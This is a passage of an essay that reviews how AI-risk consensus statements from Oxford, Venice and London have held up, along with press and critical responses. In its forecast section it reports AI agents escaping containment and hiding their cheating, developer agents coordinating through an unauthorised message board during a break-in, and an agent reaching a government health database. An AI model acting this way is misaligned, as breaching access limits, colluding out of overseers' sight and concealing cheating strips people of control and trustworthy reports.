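Little evidence suggests that they had stopped worrying about loss of control. The four conveners were the same as at Oxford, and in September *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* dealt mainly with agents that had escaped containment and tried to hide their cheating.

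### The forecast so far

The London signers expected state-level cyberattack capabilities to spread, and significant damage to occur, within a year. That year ends in April 2027, so as of December 2026 it is too early to say definitively whether they were right.

British tests of OpenAI's Astra models showed that the capability exists, and almost any criminal could afford it. But ordinary customers would first have to get around the safeguards that the testers had switched off, so the forecast now depends more on access than on what the models can do. The wording also makes the forecast easy to satisfy, since "certain" capabilities could mean anything from one useful skill to most of what an intelligence agency can do.

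The prediction of damage has less support so far. The two incidents that received the most attention at the UN in September did not involve criminals or terrorists. The first was the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the UN scientific panel, as summarised by the Center on International Cooperation, the agents were OpenAI's own and had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The second, disclosed by Australia's prime minister, was an OpenAI agent's access to a government database of health statistics.

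The signers were therefore right that AI-enabled intrusions were close, but in these cases the danger came from a different source. They had treated loss of control as a later risk, but a limited form of it appeared within three months of their meeting. Identity checks and delayed releases, two of their remedies, would have helped little because they don't stop a developer's own agents during internal testing. Better protection of critical systems, which they also proposed, helps against any intruder.

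Their demand for testing has made some progress. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. This pledge still falls short of the legal compact that the London signers wanted.

### How press and critics responded

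Press coverage often focused on the famous signatories. Futurism called the Venice statement's signatories "luminaries" and gave Hinton's affiliation as the "Turing Institute", apparently confusing it with his Turing Award. Noema praised the Venice consensus as the most substantive of the dialogues so far, but Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, had co-hosted the meeting.

One criticism is that the statements are vague about what could go wrong. This is a fair criticism of the Venice text, whose signers warned that loss of control or misuse "could lead to catastrophic outcomes" without describing how. A short consensus text has little room for such detail, and the Science paper does explain how people might lose control of an AI system. The London signers were more specific, naming attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies and air traffic control.

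Critics also object that warnings about extreme AI risk draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues raised this objection to the pause letter in March 2023. It also applies to the IDAIS statements, which contain very little about discrimination, surveillance or jobs. Bengio and colleagues replied in the first version of the Science paper, where they acknowledged that misinformation and discrimination were already evident and argued that society has to deal with present and future harms together because they often share causes and remedies.

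That reply works for some proposals but not for others. Auditors with good access to a model can look for bias as well as dangerous capabilities, and whistleblowers can report both. But a ban on self-replication doesn't help someone who loses a job because of a biased algorithm. The charge is weaker against the London statement, since cyberattacks already harm people, but its signers gave even less attention to social harms than Bengio and colleagues had.
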